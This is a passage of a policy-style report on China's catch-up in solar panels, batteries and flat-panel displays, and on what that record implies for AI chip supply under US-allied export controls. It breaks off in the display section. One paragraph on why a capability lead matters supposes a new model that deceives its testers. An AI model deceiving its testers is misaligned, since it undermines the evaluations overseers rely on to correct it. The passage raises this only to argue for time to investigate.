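# China's record of state-directed catch-up in capital-intensive technologies, and what it implies for the AI race

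## What catching up means, how China directs it, and what an AI chip needs

State-directed catch-up is an effort by a country that is behind in an industry to match the technological leaders, with its government setting the goals and supplying much of the money. China has tried it many times. Over roughly two decades, its firms went from minor producers to the world's largest makers of solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and flat-panel displays, and its memory-chip makers became serious competitors to the Korean and American leaders. Factories in all four industries cost billions of dollars before they sell anything, and unit costs fall as volume grows, so an owner who can bear years of losses has an advantage. Other Chinese efforts with similar backing have progressed slowly or failed.

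The Chinese government is now making the same kind of effort in AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, and in the machines that make them. Since 2019 the United States and its allies have increasingly restricted sales of both to China. How fast China can supply itself under those restrictions depends partly on factors common to many industries, for which the earlier cases provide evidence, and partly on a few particular machines. China's pace matters outside the chip industry because computing power limits what AI developers can build, and so affects how close a US-China AI race will be.

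### Six milestones

People use "caught up" for quite different achievements. Six dates keep them apart:

- Start of the state effort: the year in which government first commits goals and money to the industry.
- First volume production: the year in which a domestic factory first makes the product in commercial quantities, as opposed to samples.
- 10% of world output.
- Largest producer: the year in which the country's output passes that of every other country.
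- Frontier parity: making the newest product generation at about the same time and quality as the leaders.
- Equipment independence: being able to build and run factories without foreign machines, parts or materials.

A country can pass several of these tests and fail the rest. Chinese firms make most of the world's liquid-crystal panels, but China lacks equipment independence because the exposure machines in their factories come mainly from Nikon and Canon in Japan. This dependence matters little to a panel maker while the foreign supplier is willing to sell, but under an embargo it can prevent the factory from expanding.

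Chips show that a single date can be misleading. In 2023 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, released a phone with a 7 nm-class processor made by SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker. The Taiwanese firm TSMC had begun volume production of that generation in 2018. The industrial lag, meaning the years between the leader's and the follower's first volume production of the same product generation, was thus about five years. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an assessment from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7 nm chips to lithography machines that Chinese firms had stockpiled from the Dutch company ASML before export restrictions took effect. The five-year lag therefore measures how quickly SMIC learned to use ASML's machines and is little evidence of how quickly a Chinese firm could build one.

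Shares of output also depend on what one counts. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia, the American market leader, 5.9 million. That gives Huawei a fifth of the two firms' joint output by number of chips, but less than 4% by computing power, because its chips are much less powerful. The more sensible unit for accelerators is the H100-equivalent, the computing power on paper of one Nvidia H100 chip.

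Even the starting date involves some judgement. Beijing named lithography a strategic technology in its 2006 long-term science plan, so the effort to build domestic machines is arguably twenty years old. One could also count from 2019, when foreign restrictions began to give Chinese factories a strong reason to buy Chinese equipment. Progress looks slow if measured from 2006 but fairly quick if measured from 2019.

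### How the Chinese state steers an industry

Beijing names the industries it wants, while provinces and cities find the sites, the firms and much of the money. In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) used language models to sort more than 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022, and classed about 770,000 of them as industrial policies. Fiscal subsidies are the most common tool but appear in only 43% of these policies, so measuring subsidies alone would miss more than half of them. Targets appear in 79% of the policies. City governments tend to follow higher levels of government in their choice of industry, and have done so more closely since 2013, but local governments are usually the first to try new tools, which higher levels then adopt. As an industry grows, the tools shift from help for new entrants to support for research and supply chains. These figures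 count a one-page city notice the same as a national fund, so they don't show how large each tool is, only how common.

The five-year plans are at the top of the system. In the plan for 2021 to 2025, the government aimed to raise the country's research and development spending by more than 7% a year. Made in China 2025, which the State Council issued in 2015, was more specific. It called for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and key materials by 2020, and 70% by 2025. Courts don't enforce these targets, but banks and local officials learn from them which industries Beijing will support, and that signal probably helps a young firm more than the text of the plan does.

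China's main tool for funding semiconductors is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which buys shares in chip companies. The finance ministry and other state investors put about 139 billion yuan into its first phase in 2014, 204 billion into the second in 2019 and 344 billion (some $47 billion) into the third in 2024. The third phase prioritizes chipmaking equipment, which CSIS reads as an admission that lithography is still the weak point.

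Cities and provinces also take stakes in companies. In 2020 investors led by the city of Hefei put 7 billion yuan into the main business of NIO, an electric-car maker short of cash, in return for about 24% of it. A city that invests this way hopes to profit from the shares and to attract suppliers to the area around the factory. Cheap credit and cheap land are harder to see because they reduce what a company pays instead of giving it money. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that cheap credit, cheap land, cash subsidies and tax breaks together cost about 4% of China's national income each year.

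Purchase mandates apply to the buyers of equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers that add capacity to buy at least half of the equipment from Chinese firms. The rule is unpublished. If chipmakers follow it, Chinese toolmakers gain experience that money alone cannot provide, because their machines run for thousands of hours in a working factory, with a customer who has to report every fault and wait for the repair.

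The system has well-known problems. Fang and colleagues find overcapacity, and often poor results in regions that simply copy a pioneer's policies. CSIS describes money tied up in politically favoured projects that do not work, and local officials who exaggerate progress because good news wins them attention in Beijing. One of its examples is an electron-beam lithography machine that Hangzhou announced in 2025. Chinese media presented it as a way around the export controls, but such a machine draws the circuit point by point and is far too slow for mass production. It is therefore safer to date a milestone from products that customers have bought and outsiders have taken apart than from announcements.

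### How an AI accelerator is made

An accelerator consists of several pieces of silicon in one package, and making one requires at least three industries: logic chips, memory and packaging.

Making an AI chip begins with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon coated with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine projects light through a mask that carries the pattern of one layer of the circuit. Other machines then etch away or deposit material according to the pattern. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers and must align each with those beneath it to within a few nanometres.

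Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer features. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and immersion DUV adds a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. ASML is the only company that sells them, and the most advanced chips depend on them. A factory without EUV can still reach the 7 nm class (the name of a generation, no longer the size of any actual part) by multipatterning, exposing one layer several times to print finer features than a single exposure allows. Each additional exposure takes machine time and adds another chance of misalignment.

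Once the layers are complete, the factory tests the wafer and cuts it into dies, the individual pieces of silicon. The die that does the arithmetic is the logic die. Yield is the share of dies that work, and it depends heavily on their size. In the simplest model, where defects fall at random over the wafer,

yield = e^(−A × D),

with A the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose that a factory has 0.2 defects per square centimetre. Of dies measuring 665 mm², about 26% will work; of dies measuring 400 mm², about 45% will. These happen to be the approximate sizes of the logic dies in Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, and in its successor of 2026, the Ascend 950. The defect rate is only an illustration, but Epoch AI thinks that yield was the likely reason for the smaller die, because the new chip relies much more on SMIC's less mature process.

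The logic die cannot work without data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A memory maker produces dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, then thins them, stacks them and connects them vertically. The stack holds much more memory than a single die with the same footprint. China's small supply of HBM currently limits how many accelerators it can make.

The last step is packaging. A packaging firm mounts the logic dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon containing only dense wiring, which connects them over thousands of short paths. Because a single logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 mm², designers who want more computing power put several into one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. A fault at this stage is expensive because it can waste all the good silicon already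 in the package.

A chip can have a Chinese name even if little of it was made in China. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea. Indigenization, the replacement of foreign products, machines and materials with domestic ones, therefore has to succeed separately in logic, memory and packaging, and in the equipment for each.

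### Export controls, 2019 to 2026

Foreign governments can intervene at any of these stages, and over seven years they have intervened at most of them. American rules also reach many goods from other countries if their makers use American technology, which is how Washington can stop a Taiwanese factory from serving a Chinese customer. The main steps are these:

- 2019: In May the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so that American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. The Dutch government, under American pressure, held back the licence that ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China.
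- 2020: Washington extended its rules to foreign factories that made chips for Huawei, which cost Huawei its supply from TSMC. In December it put SMIC on the Entity List.
- October 2022: The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and of equipment for making advanced chips, to China as a whole.
- 2023: Japan began to control 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands began to require licences for its more advanced immersion DUV machines in September. In October the United States tightened its chip limits to catch models that Nvidia had redesigned to pass under them.
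- 2024: The Netherlands extended its licensing to two older immersion DUV models in September. In December the United States restricted HBM and further kinds of equipment.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.
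- September 2025: The Commerce Department extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the change in November for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.
- May 2026: The department confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any firm with a parent company headquartered in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) treats this as the end of a possible 18-month gap in enforcement. The lawyers cited by Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, saw more of a clarification than a new curb.
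- 19 November 2026: A new US rule covers remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres, in any country, that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires one for such chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

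The threshold for "significant" in the November rule is fairly low. Morrison Foerster puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance (the measure US rules use for chips), or roughly 760 H100s. Frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips.

Congress may go further. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July to put three measures on China into the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; Washington still allows sales of the older H200 case by case. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track advanced chips after shipment, by location or by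 inventory. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

The MATCH Act is probably the most important of the three for catch-up, because it covers machines that Chinese factories already own. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, and a stockpile loses value without them. In October IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) described a ban on sales and servicing that put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. Negotiators have since softened the servicing ban, so ASML could service restricted machines with American permission. In late November EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reported that the Dutch government was still resisting the limits on DUV equipment. The act is not law yet, and on 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting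 ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the equipment restrictions might have to wait until 2027.

### Why a lead matters for safety

The capability lead is how far the leading country's best AI is ahead of its rival's, usually given in months. A lead can help safety because it gives developers time to delay a model without falling behind. Suppose American companies are twelve months ahead and find signs that a new model deceives its testers. They could hold the model back for three months to look for the cause and very likely still be first. With a two-month lead, the same delay might well lose them first place, and anyone inside the company who argued for it would have a much harder time. But a leader may choose to press on instead, or may lose its lead to a rival that hires its staff, learns from its publications or steals its models. A twelve-month lead also may not allow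 a twelve-month pause, since a follower who knows what works can often cover the same ground faster than the leader did. A shortage of accelerators slows such a follower even when it knows exactly what to build, which is why the speed of China's chip industry matters for safety.

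## The history of solar panels and batteries

Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries are the most favourable cases in China's record. Chinese firms in both industries have passed all six milestones or come very close. The solar industry grew on exports and money from city governments, and Beijing later stepped in to save it. Car-battery makers grew in a domestic market that Beijing created and, for about four years, largely closed to foreign cells.

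| Milestone | Solar panels | Lithium-ion batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the state effort | 2001, with city money | 2001, with national research money |
| First volume production | about 2002 | about 2000 |
| 10% of world output | about 2006 | mid-2000s |
| Largest producer | 2008 | about 2015 |
| Frontier parity | 2007 for standard panels, late 2010s for the best cells | about 2020 |
| Equipment independence | about 2020 | late 2010s, for most machines |

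The battery dates are rougher than the solar ones, because phone and laptop cells dominated the early output and car cells the later.

### Solar: a business built on exports

Solar panels are made from polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. Manufacturers melt it into ingots, saw the ingots into wafers and turn the wafers into cells, which convert light into current. They then wire the cells together and seal them under glass to make a module, the panel that customers buy. Each stage uses its own machines and makes a product that is easy to ship, so a newcomer can enter at one stage and buy everything else it needs.

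When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it made less than 1% of the world's solar panels, according to *Trailing—or Governing—the Market?* (Nahm 2023), a history of Chinese solar policy. Many founders of the early firms were Chinese scientists who had trained abroad, especially at the University of New South Wales in Australia. Cities wanted these firms to build factories locally. The city of Wuxi invested $6 million in one such firm, Suntech, for 75% of its shares, and Suntech opened its first plant there.

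Chinese solar companies got much of their technology by buying production equipment. The German firm Centrotherm began selling production lines to Chinese customers in 2000, and other European and American suppliers followed. A turnkey line comes with the process already worked out, so its owner can make a competitive cell without having developed one. The founder of LDK, which entered the wafer business in 2006, had made his fortune from protective gloves. By 2007, Nahm finds, Chinese companies were mass-producing modules at least as efficient as their competitors', although Chinese laboratories still lagged. The companies caught up this early because the standard product changed slowly and they could buy the machines to make it.

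Most of the customers were foreign too. Germany improved its solar subsidies in 2004, Spain became a large market soon after, and Chinese firms exported more than 90% of what they made. Trina Solar, one of the leaders, earned 81% of its 2007 revenue in Germany and Spain and 2% in China. Some of the capital also came from abroad. *The green leap forward?* (Szunomár, 2026) recounts that Suntech listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2005 and five more Chinese solar firms joined American exchanges in the next two years. In 2008, about seven years after Wuxi's investment, China became the world's largest producer.

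### The rescue of 2009 to 2013

The financial crisis then led Spain and other European governments to cut their solar subsidies, and Chinese firms' orders collapsed. In 2009 China's central government offered its first national subsidies for domestic solar power, and in 2011 it extended a feed-in tariff (a guaranteed price for each unit of electricity) to the whole country. Domestic demand grew slowly, with installations equal to 4% of Chinese production in 2010 and 15% in 2012.

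Chinese solar manufacturers kept expanding even as their plants used less of their capacity. Trina quadrupled its cell-making capacity from 600 to 2,400 megawatts between 2009 and 2012, while the average Chinese solar plant's utilization fell from just over 60% in 2009 to just under 50% in 2011. State-owned banks supplied the loans, and local governments often guaranteed them because officials' promotions depended partly on growth and employment figures. According to company filings cited by Nahm, Trina broke the terms of its loans in 2011 and 2012, and the lenders waived the breach both times. An ordinary commercial bank might have stopped the expansion at that point.

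By 2012 Chinese factories could make one and a half times as many panels as the world was buying. The European Union and the United States opened trade cases and later imposed tariffs, and Chinese exports to the two markets fell by 35% in 2012. Hundreds of firms stopped production, according to CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, and in 2013 Suntech and LDK collapsed. Beijing responded by raising its 2015 target for installed solar power from 21 to 35 gigawatts, and the country reached 43 gigawatts.

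With the home market secure, the central government began to focus more on quality and cost. From the end of 2015 it cut the feed-in tariff each year, and in 2018 it moved to auctions. Its Top Runner programme, which began in 2015, reserved part of each year's installations for panels above a set efficiency and gave the contracts to the lowest bidder that met the standard. The reserved capacity grew from 1 gigawatt in 2015 to 10 gigawatts in 2017. Chinese manufacturers now change technology quickly. A cell design called TOPCon went from 8% to 70% of the market in three years. Average efficiency in mass production rose from 21.8% for the leading design of 2018 to 25.4% for TOPCon in 2024. CSIS also credits the Chinese firm LONGi with the world record for a cell that combines silicon with perovskite, a newer light-absorbing material.

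### Did Beijing lead or follow?

Nahm argues that the central government responded to local governments more than it guided them, and that the solar industry first grew without direction from Beijing. The dates mostly support this. Beijing began subsidizing demand for wind power in 1997 but didn't do so for solar until 2009, when China was already the largest producer. Even after that, Jiangsu and Hebei projected rapid growth in solar factories but only modest growth in the use of renewable power in their provincial plans.

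But central money arrived earlier than that account suggests. Szunomár describes national programmes from 1996 to bring solar power to remote villages, including 2.6 billion yuan for townships in 2002, and connects them with the rise of Trina and Yingli. In 2006 Beijing classed solar as a key industry, which gave manufacturers research money, cheap export loans and export insurance. Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) searched legal records for *Ray of Hope?*, and the earliest formal city subsidy they found dates from 2007. Nahm himself credits national research programmes with drawing the scientists home, and the central state owned most of the banks that financed the expansion.

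Beijing paid for much of the solar industry, but founders and cities mostly decided which firms to start, which cells to make and how many factories to build. By contrast, the central government singled out lithography in 2006 and has set the goals for it since. Solar is therefore weak evidence that a central plan can produce a particular machine by a set date, and better evidence of how fast Chinese firms expand once they can buy a process that works.

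### Replacing foreign polysilicon and machines

China took longer to catch up in the inputs to solar panels, such as polysilicon, than in the panels themselves. In 2010 China, the United States, Germany, South Korea and Japan each held between 15% and 30% of the polysilicon market, according to the International Energy Agency's *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022). Chinese firms were still buying whole factories from abroad. pv magazine's *China* (2010) reports that a Centrotherm subsidiary did all the planning for a state company's polysilicon plant in Ningxia and supplied the basic engineering, the process knowledge and the reactors.

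Over the next five years China added polysilicon capacity twice as fast as the rest of the world. Prices fell by 70%, and many foreign producers shut down or shrank. China also put anti-dumping duties on American and Korean polysilicon. It made about 80% of the world's polysilicon in 2021 and 93% in 2024, when it also made 97% of the wafers, 92% of the cells and 86% of the panels. HKUST's *Global Supply Chain Report DEC2025 Solar* (2025) estimates that China's share of panels is still about 85%, despite new factories in Southeast Asia, India and the United States.

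Production equipment followed a similar path. The national solar plan of 2012 called for Chinese suppliers to provide 80% of it by 2015. The American supplier GT Advanced Technologies had sold polysilicon equipment to a series of Chinese plants, but Chinese toolmakers won the big contracts in a later wave of construction, according to Bernreuter Research's *Chinese equipment makers capture domestic polysilicon market*. The ten largest makers of solar production equipment are now all in China, according to the IEA's *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains*. At least one Chinese toolmaker, Shenzhen S.C, has taken over Centrotherm's old role of selling complete cell lines abroad. The company told TaiyangNews that it had delivered lines for more than 100 gigawatts of cells (*Shenzhen S.C Expands Overseas Turnkey Strategy With Localized Service Model*).

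So replacing foreign equipment took about twenty years from Centrotherm's first sale, or about ten from when state companies were still ordering German factories. Throughout, Chinese engineers could buy, run and take apart the machines they meant to replace.

### Why panels became so cheap

Economists often describe falling prices with a learning curve, in which the price drops by a fixed fraction each time the industry's cumulative output doubles:

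price = P₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b), with a learning rate of 1 − 2^(−b),

where Q is everything made so far, and P₀ and Q₀ are the starting price and quantity. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues report that module prices fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019, while the world's installed solar capacity grew 173-fold. That growth amounts to about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 28% off the price. The industry was still on its historic curve in June 2026, according to Willis (2026), in *ITRPV 2026*.

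The curve describes a pattern that has several causes. Some of the savings came from learning in the ordinary sense. Factories switched to diamond-coated wire, which wastes less silicon when cutting wafers, and made wafers larger and cells more efficient. Between 2010 and 2021, the silicon needed per watt fell by almost 60%. Other savings came from scale, as bigger plants cost less per unit of capacity and firms brought several stages of production under one roof.

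Part of China's cost advantage in solar panels came from low electricity prices. Electricity makes up over 40% of the cost of polysilicon, and Chinese producers paid almost 30% less for it than the global industrial average. Much of the polysilicon is made in Xinjiang, where the United States has found forced labour and from which it now bars goods. In years of glut, firms also sold below cost, which lowers the prices on the learning curve even when production has not improved. In 2022 the International Energy Agency put Chinese production costs 35% below Europe's and 20% below America's, but only 10% below India's.

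### Batteries: from phones to cars

Sony sold the first commercial lithium-ion battery in 1991, and Japanese companies made nearly all such batteries for the rest of the decade. Samsung SDI and LG Chem of South Korea overtook them in cells for phones and laptops around 2011.

The Chinese challengers also began with small cells. Wang Chuanfu, a chemist, founded BYD in Shenzhen in 1995. The company could not afford automated Japanese production lines, so it divided the work into steps that people could do by hand with simple jigs. By about 2000 it was selling lithium-ion cells to Motorola, which put it some nine years behind Sony.

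CATL, now the world's largest battery maker, has partly foreign origins. Robin Zeng and his partners founded its forerunner, ATL, in 1999. ATL licensed a cell design from Bell Labs in the United States and had to change the chemistry because the cells swelled. The Japanese company TDK bought ATL in 2005. In 2011 Zeng and other investors spun off the car-battery business as CATL, a Chinese-owned company in the coastal city of Ningde. BMW's Chinese joint venture was an early customer, and CATL learned what a carmaker needs from the venture's detailed specifications.

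By then the government had been funding electric-vehicle research for a decade. Szunomár traces the effort to 2001, when a national research programme set aside 2 billion yuan for carmakers, universities and institutes. Purchase subsidies began in pilot cities in 2009 and ran until the end of 2022. In the early years, private buyers could get up to 60,000 yuan from the central government for a battery-powered car, and many cities added their own money. Scott Kennedy of CSIS has estimated that Chinese support for electric vehicles totalled about $231 billion from 2009 to 2023. Chinese subsidies gave battery makers their first customers, as German and Spanish subsidies had done for solar firms, but this time the Chinese government could attach conditions.

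### The supplier list

The most important condition for vehicle subsidies concerned who made the battery. In March 2015 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set standards for makers of car batteries and began publishing a list of firms that met them. Applying was formally voluntary, but in 2016 officials tied the list to the subsidies, so a carmaker using an unlisted battery risked losing thousands of dollars on each car. By that June the ministry had approved 57 firms. Neither LG Chem nor Samsung SDI was among them, although both had opened car-battery factories in China in 2015.

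JAC, a Chinese carmaker, quickly responded by stopping production of a model that used Samsung cells. The Korean factories ran far below capacity and turned to exports. A quarrel over an American missile-defence system in South Korea probably helped to keep the Korean firms out. In November 2016 the ministry proposed to raise the minimum capacity for firms on the list from 0.2 to 8 gigawatt-hours of cells a year, which only BYD and CATL could meet at the time. CATL passed Panasonic in 2017 to become the world's largest maker of car batteries, and the ministry abolished the list in June 2019.

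The list's effect on CATL's rise is hard to measure, because the Chinese car market was growing very fast in the same years and CATL already had BMW as a customer. The list gave Chinese firms several years of sales that better-established rivals would have competed for. But protection alone does not explain why, by 2024, CATL was also the largest supplier outside China, where carmakers could buy from anyone.

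Nie (2025), in *Do Industrial Policies Promote Equitable Economic Growth in China?*, describes the government's approach to electric vehicles as competition across the industry, with no winners chosen in advance, and cites Tesla's entry as a deliberate opening of the market. That seems right for cars, but in batteries, Chinese firms competed fiercely with each other while the strongest foreign firms were shut out.

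### Cheap chemistry, materials and machines

Chinese firms also won with lithium iron phosphate (LFP), a battery chemistry that others had mostly passed over. LFP cells contain no nickel or cobalt. They are cheaper, last longer and catch fire less easily than the nickel-based cells that Korean and Japanese makers preferred, but they store less energy per kilogram. North American and French institutions owned the original patents and let Chinese firms use them on easy terms inside China.

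Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries came to lead the Chinese market even though government subsidies had favoured their nickel-based rivals. From 2017 the subsidies paid more for batteries with a higher energy density, which pushed carmakers towards nickel, and LFP's share fell. As the subsidies shrank, buyers went back to LFP, which was cheaper. CATL in 2019 and BYD in 2020 introduced designs that pack cells into the battery case without separate modules, which recovered much of the range lost by using LFP. LFP overtook nickel-based cells in China in 2021, and by 2024 it made up close to half of the world's electric-car batteries.

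As China's battery production grew, the country also gained control of the inputs. It now makes more than four-fifths of the world's cathode material and nine-tenths of its anode material, which form the two electrodes of a cell. China's early battery factories used Japanese and Korean machines to coat and wind the electrodes, but by the late 2010s domestic toolmakers such as Wuxi Lead supplied most of the equipment and had begun to export it. In July 2025 Beijing restricted the export of technology for making LFP cathodes.

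The average price of a battery pack fell from well over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $115 in 2024 and $108 in 2025, according to the annual survey by the research firm BloombergNEF. In 2024 CATL supplied 38% of the batteries in the world's new electric cars and BYD 17%.

### The cost of building too much

Both industries have kept expanding after supply outgrew demand. After China promised in 2020 to become carbon-neutral, local governments again offered solar firms land, tax breaks and finance. By 2024 the world's factories could make more than twice as many modules as were installed. Module prices halved in 2023 and fell by another quarter in 2024. CSIS counts over 40 smaller firms that went bankrupt, were acquired or left the business, and the five largest firms cut more than 30% of their workers in 2024.

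Two years later the losses continue. Six of the leading companies lost a total of about 25 billion yuan ($3.7 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026), and most of the six owe more than three-quarters of the value of their assets. *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿* (魏, 2026) reports a combined loss of 31.4 billion yuan for a wider group of 22 manufacturers. The same article gives two reasons to doubt a quick recovery: new installations in China fell by 54% compared with the same months of 2025, and at the end of October producers held enough unsold polysilicon for more than six months of demand. More than 90% of China's major solar manufacturers report net losses, according to *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026).

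Beijing has tried to shrink the solar industry rather than leave the task entirely to the market. In December 2025, polysilicon producers and their industry association set up a company with 3 billion yuan of capital to buy out and close inefficient plants. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) describes new standards on energy use and cost accounting, meant to stop sales below cost and speed up mergers. These measures address the same problem Nahm found in 2013, and local officials still have much the same reasons to build.

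The top battery makers, at least, have suffered less. CATL earned about 51 billion yuan in 2024, during a price war. Weaker firms did badly. OptimumNano, for a time one of China's three largest makers of car batteries, grew because of demand from subsidized buses, ran out of cash in 2018 when the subsidies fell, and went bankrupt the next year with debts of about 20 billion yuan. In 2016 the finance ministry also named five companies that had fraudulently claimed about 1 billion yuan in subsidies for vehicles that did not exist or did not qualify.

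The waste was part of how China caught up. Cheap loans let dozens of firms attempt the same thing, and the survivors were very strong. Low prices also ruined competitors abroad. CSIS cites the bankruptcies of Norwegian Crystals in 2023 and the Swiss firm Meyer Burger in 2025, and argues that the present crisis is entrenching China's lead. Chinese shareholders, banks and local taxpayers have paid for much of that lead, and the solar firms have yet to show that they can earn a steady profit from it.

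### What chip machinery has in common with them

Several features made these industries fast, and chip machinery shares only some of them.

The largest difference is what a newcomer can buy. Solar and battery firms bought production equipment and learned by running it. China's chip factories have done the same, and TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) reported in March that their equipment imports were still growing, though more slowly. But a company that wants to build lithography machines cannot order a turnkey factory to make them. Even where equipment is for sale, buying it does not guarantee success. The Swedish battery maker Northvolt bought equipment from Wuxi Lead but never reached its planned output, and it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025.

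Solar firms could also start with an easy step, assembling modules. This takes modest investment and little know-how, which is why 38 countries could do it in 2021. Chinese firms started there and later moved into making wafers, polysilicon and production machinery. A lithography machine also has separable parts, including the light source, the lens and the stage that moves the wafer, but a chip factory can't use the machine until those parts work together to within nanometres.

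Solar cells, batteries and chipmaking tools also differ in how much a defect matters. A flawed solar cell produces somewhat less current and sells for somewhat less. Battery makers need more care because a bad cell can catch fire, but BYD could begin with phone batteries and move on to cheap cars. A lithography machine that misplaces a layer spoils every wafer that goes through it. Older chips have coarser features that tolerate more error, so Chinese toolmakers can start with equipment for those, and they could once start with equipment for solar factories too. Feng and Tracy, in *Domestic Equipment Suppliers in China Seek Both Semiconductor and Solar Industry Growth*, describe some 80 Chinese makers of chip equipment, many of them former military institutes that had sold only to colleges and laboratories.

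Domestic demand is the feature of the solar and battery industries that applies best to chipmaking equipment. China is one of the largest buyers of this equipment, and the government can steer orders to domestic suppliers much as it did with its list of approved battery makers. But solar factories make billions of cells a year, while ASML sells only a few hundred lithography machines, so a Chinese rival would have far fewer chances to find and correct its mistakes.

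Finally, foreign governments acted against solar and battery firms late, and mostly by taxing their products. Centrotherm remained free to sell its equipment to China. The chip controls restrict inputs, and they arrived before Chinese toolmakers could replace those inputs. But the controls also help these toolmakers, because a chip factory under embargo may have to accept a worse Chinese machine and help to improve it, whereas a Chinese solar toolmaker had to offer a better bargain than Centrotherm. Replacing foreign solar equipment took ten to twenty years, with foreign machines freely available to study but no embargo pushing buyers toward Chinese ones. The embargo's effect on buyers is the main reason to expect faster progress in lithography, a much harder product. The history of panels and batteries offers little other support for that expectation.

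## The history of flat-panel displays

Flat-panel displays resemble chips more than solar panels or batteries do. A liquid-crystal display (LCD) consists of two thin sheets of glass with liquid crystal between them. One sheet carries transistors that control every dot of the picture, and factories build these layer by layer with lithography, much as chipmakers do. Yield matters because a single faulty line of transistors can ruin a screen. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in the Display Industry?* (2024), a report from a Washington think tank, puts the overlap between the two manufacturing processes at close to 70%. But a display factory only has to align each layer with the last to within a few microns, about a thousand times the margin a chip factory has.

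The industry numbers LCD plants by the size of the glass sheets they handle. A Gen 5 plant handles sheets of about 1.1 by 1.3 metres, while a Gen 10.5 plant handles sheets of about 2.9 by 3.4 metres and can cut eight 65-inch television panels from each. Reaching the LCD frontier has therefore mostly meant building a bigger plant with bigger machines, whereas each new generation of chips needs finer features.

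China has passed most of the milestones in LCDs and has nearly done the same in OLED screens, whose pixels emit their own light. The dates for reaching 10% of output are approximate.

| Milestone | LCD | OLED |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the state effort | early 2000s | about 2012 |
| First volume production | about 2005 | about 2014; flexible screens 2017 |
| 10% of world output | about 2012 | about 2020 |
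| Largest producer | 2017 | 2024, by area |
| Frontier parity | 2017 | close, but not for the best panels |
| Equipment independence | not reached | not reached |

### How BOE bought its way in

China's largest panel maker, BOE (京东方), grew out of a struggling state electronics factory in Beijing. In 2002, the Korean memory maker Hynix needed cash and put its LCD business, Hydis, up for sale. According to SK hynix's *hynix signed an MOU with BOE* (2002), BOE wanted Hydis's technology and manufacturing know-how to make LCDs its core business. Liu and Kao, in *Hynix signs MOU to sell HYDIS TFT LCD assets to China's BOE*, reported a price of $380 million. The sale closed in 2003, and that June BOE set up a company in Beijing to build a Gen 5 line. According to DIGITIMES, BOE owned 50% of the new company and BOE's Korean subsidiary owned 25%.

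The line began production in 2005, about three years after the first Gen 5 plant in South Korea. Panel prices were falling, and BOE lost more than 3 billion yuan over 2005 and 2006. The Korean subsidiary went into court receivership in 2006. SupplyChainBrain notes that the purchase is still controversial in South Korea because BOE kept the know-how while the Korean business failed. But BOE had bought the business openly from a willing seller. BOE now had engineers and a working process, but no money for the next plant.

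### Hefei puts up the equity

Panel prices move in cycles. Manufacturers order plants when prices are high, the plants open together two or three years later, and prices collapse. A company that builds a plant during the slump can open it in time for the recovery, if it can get financing. Korean companies gained on Japanese ones this way in the 1990s.

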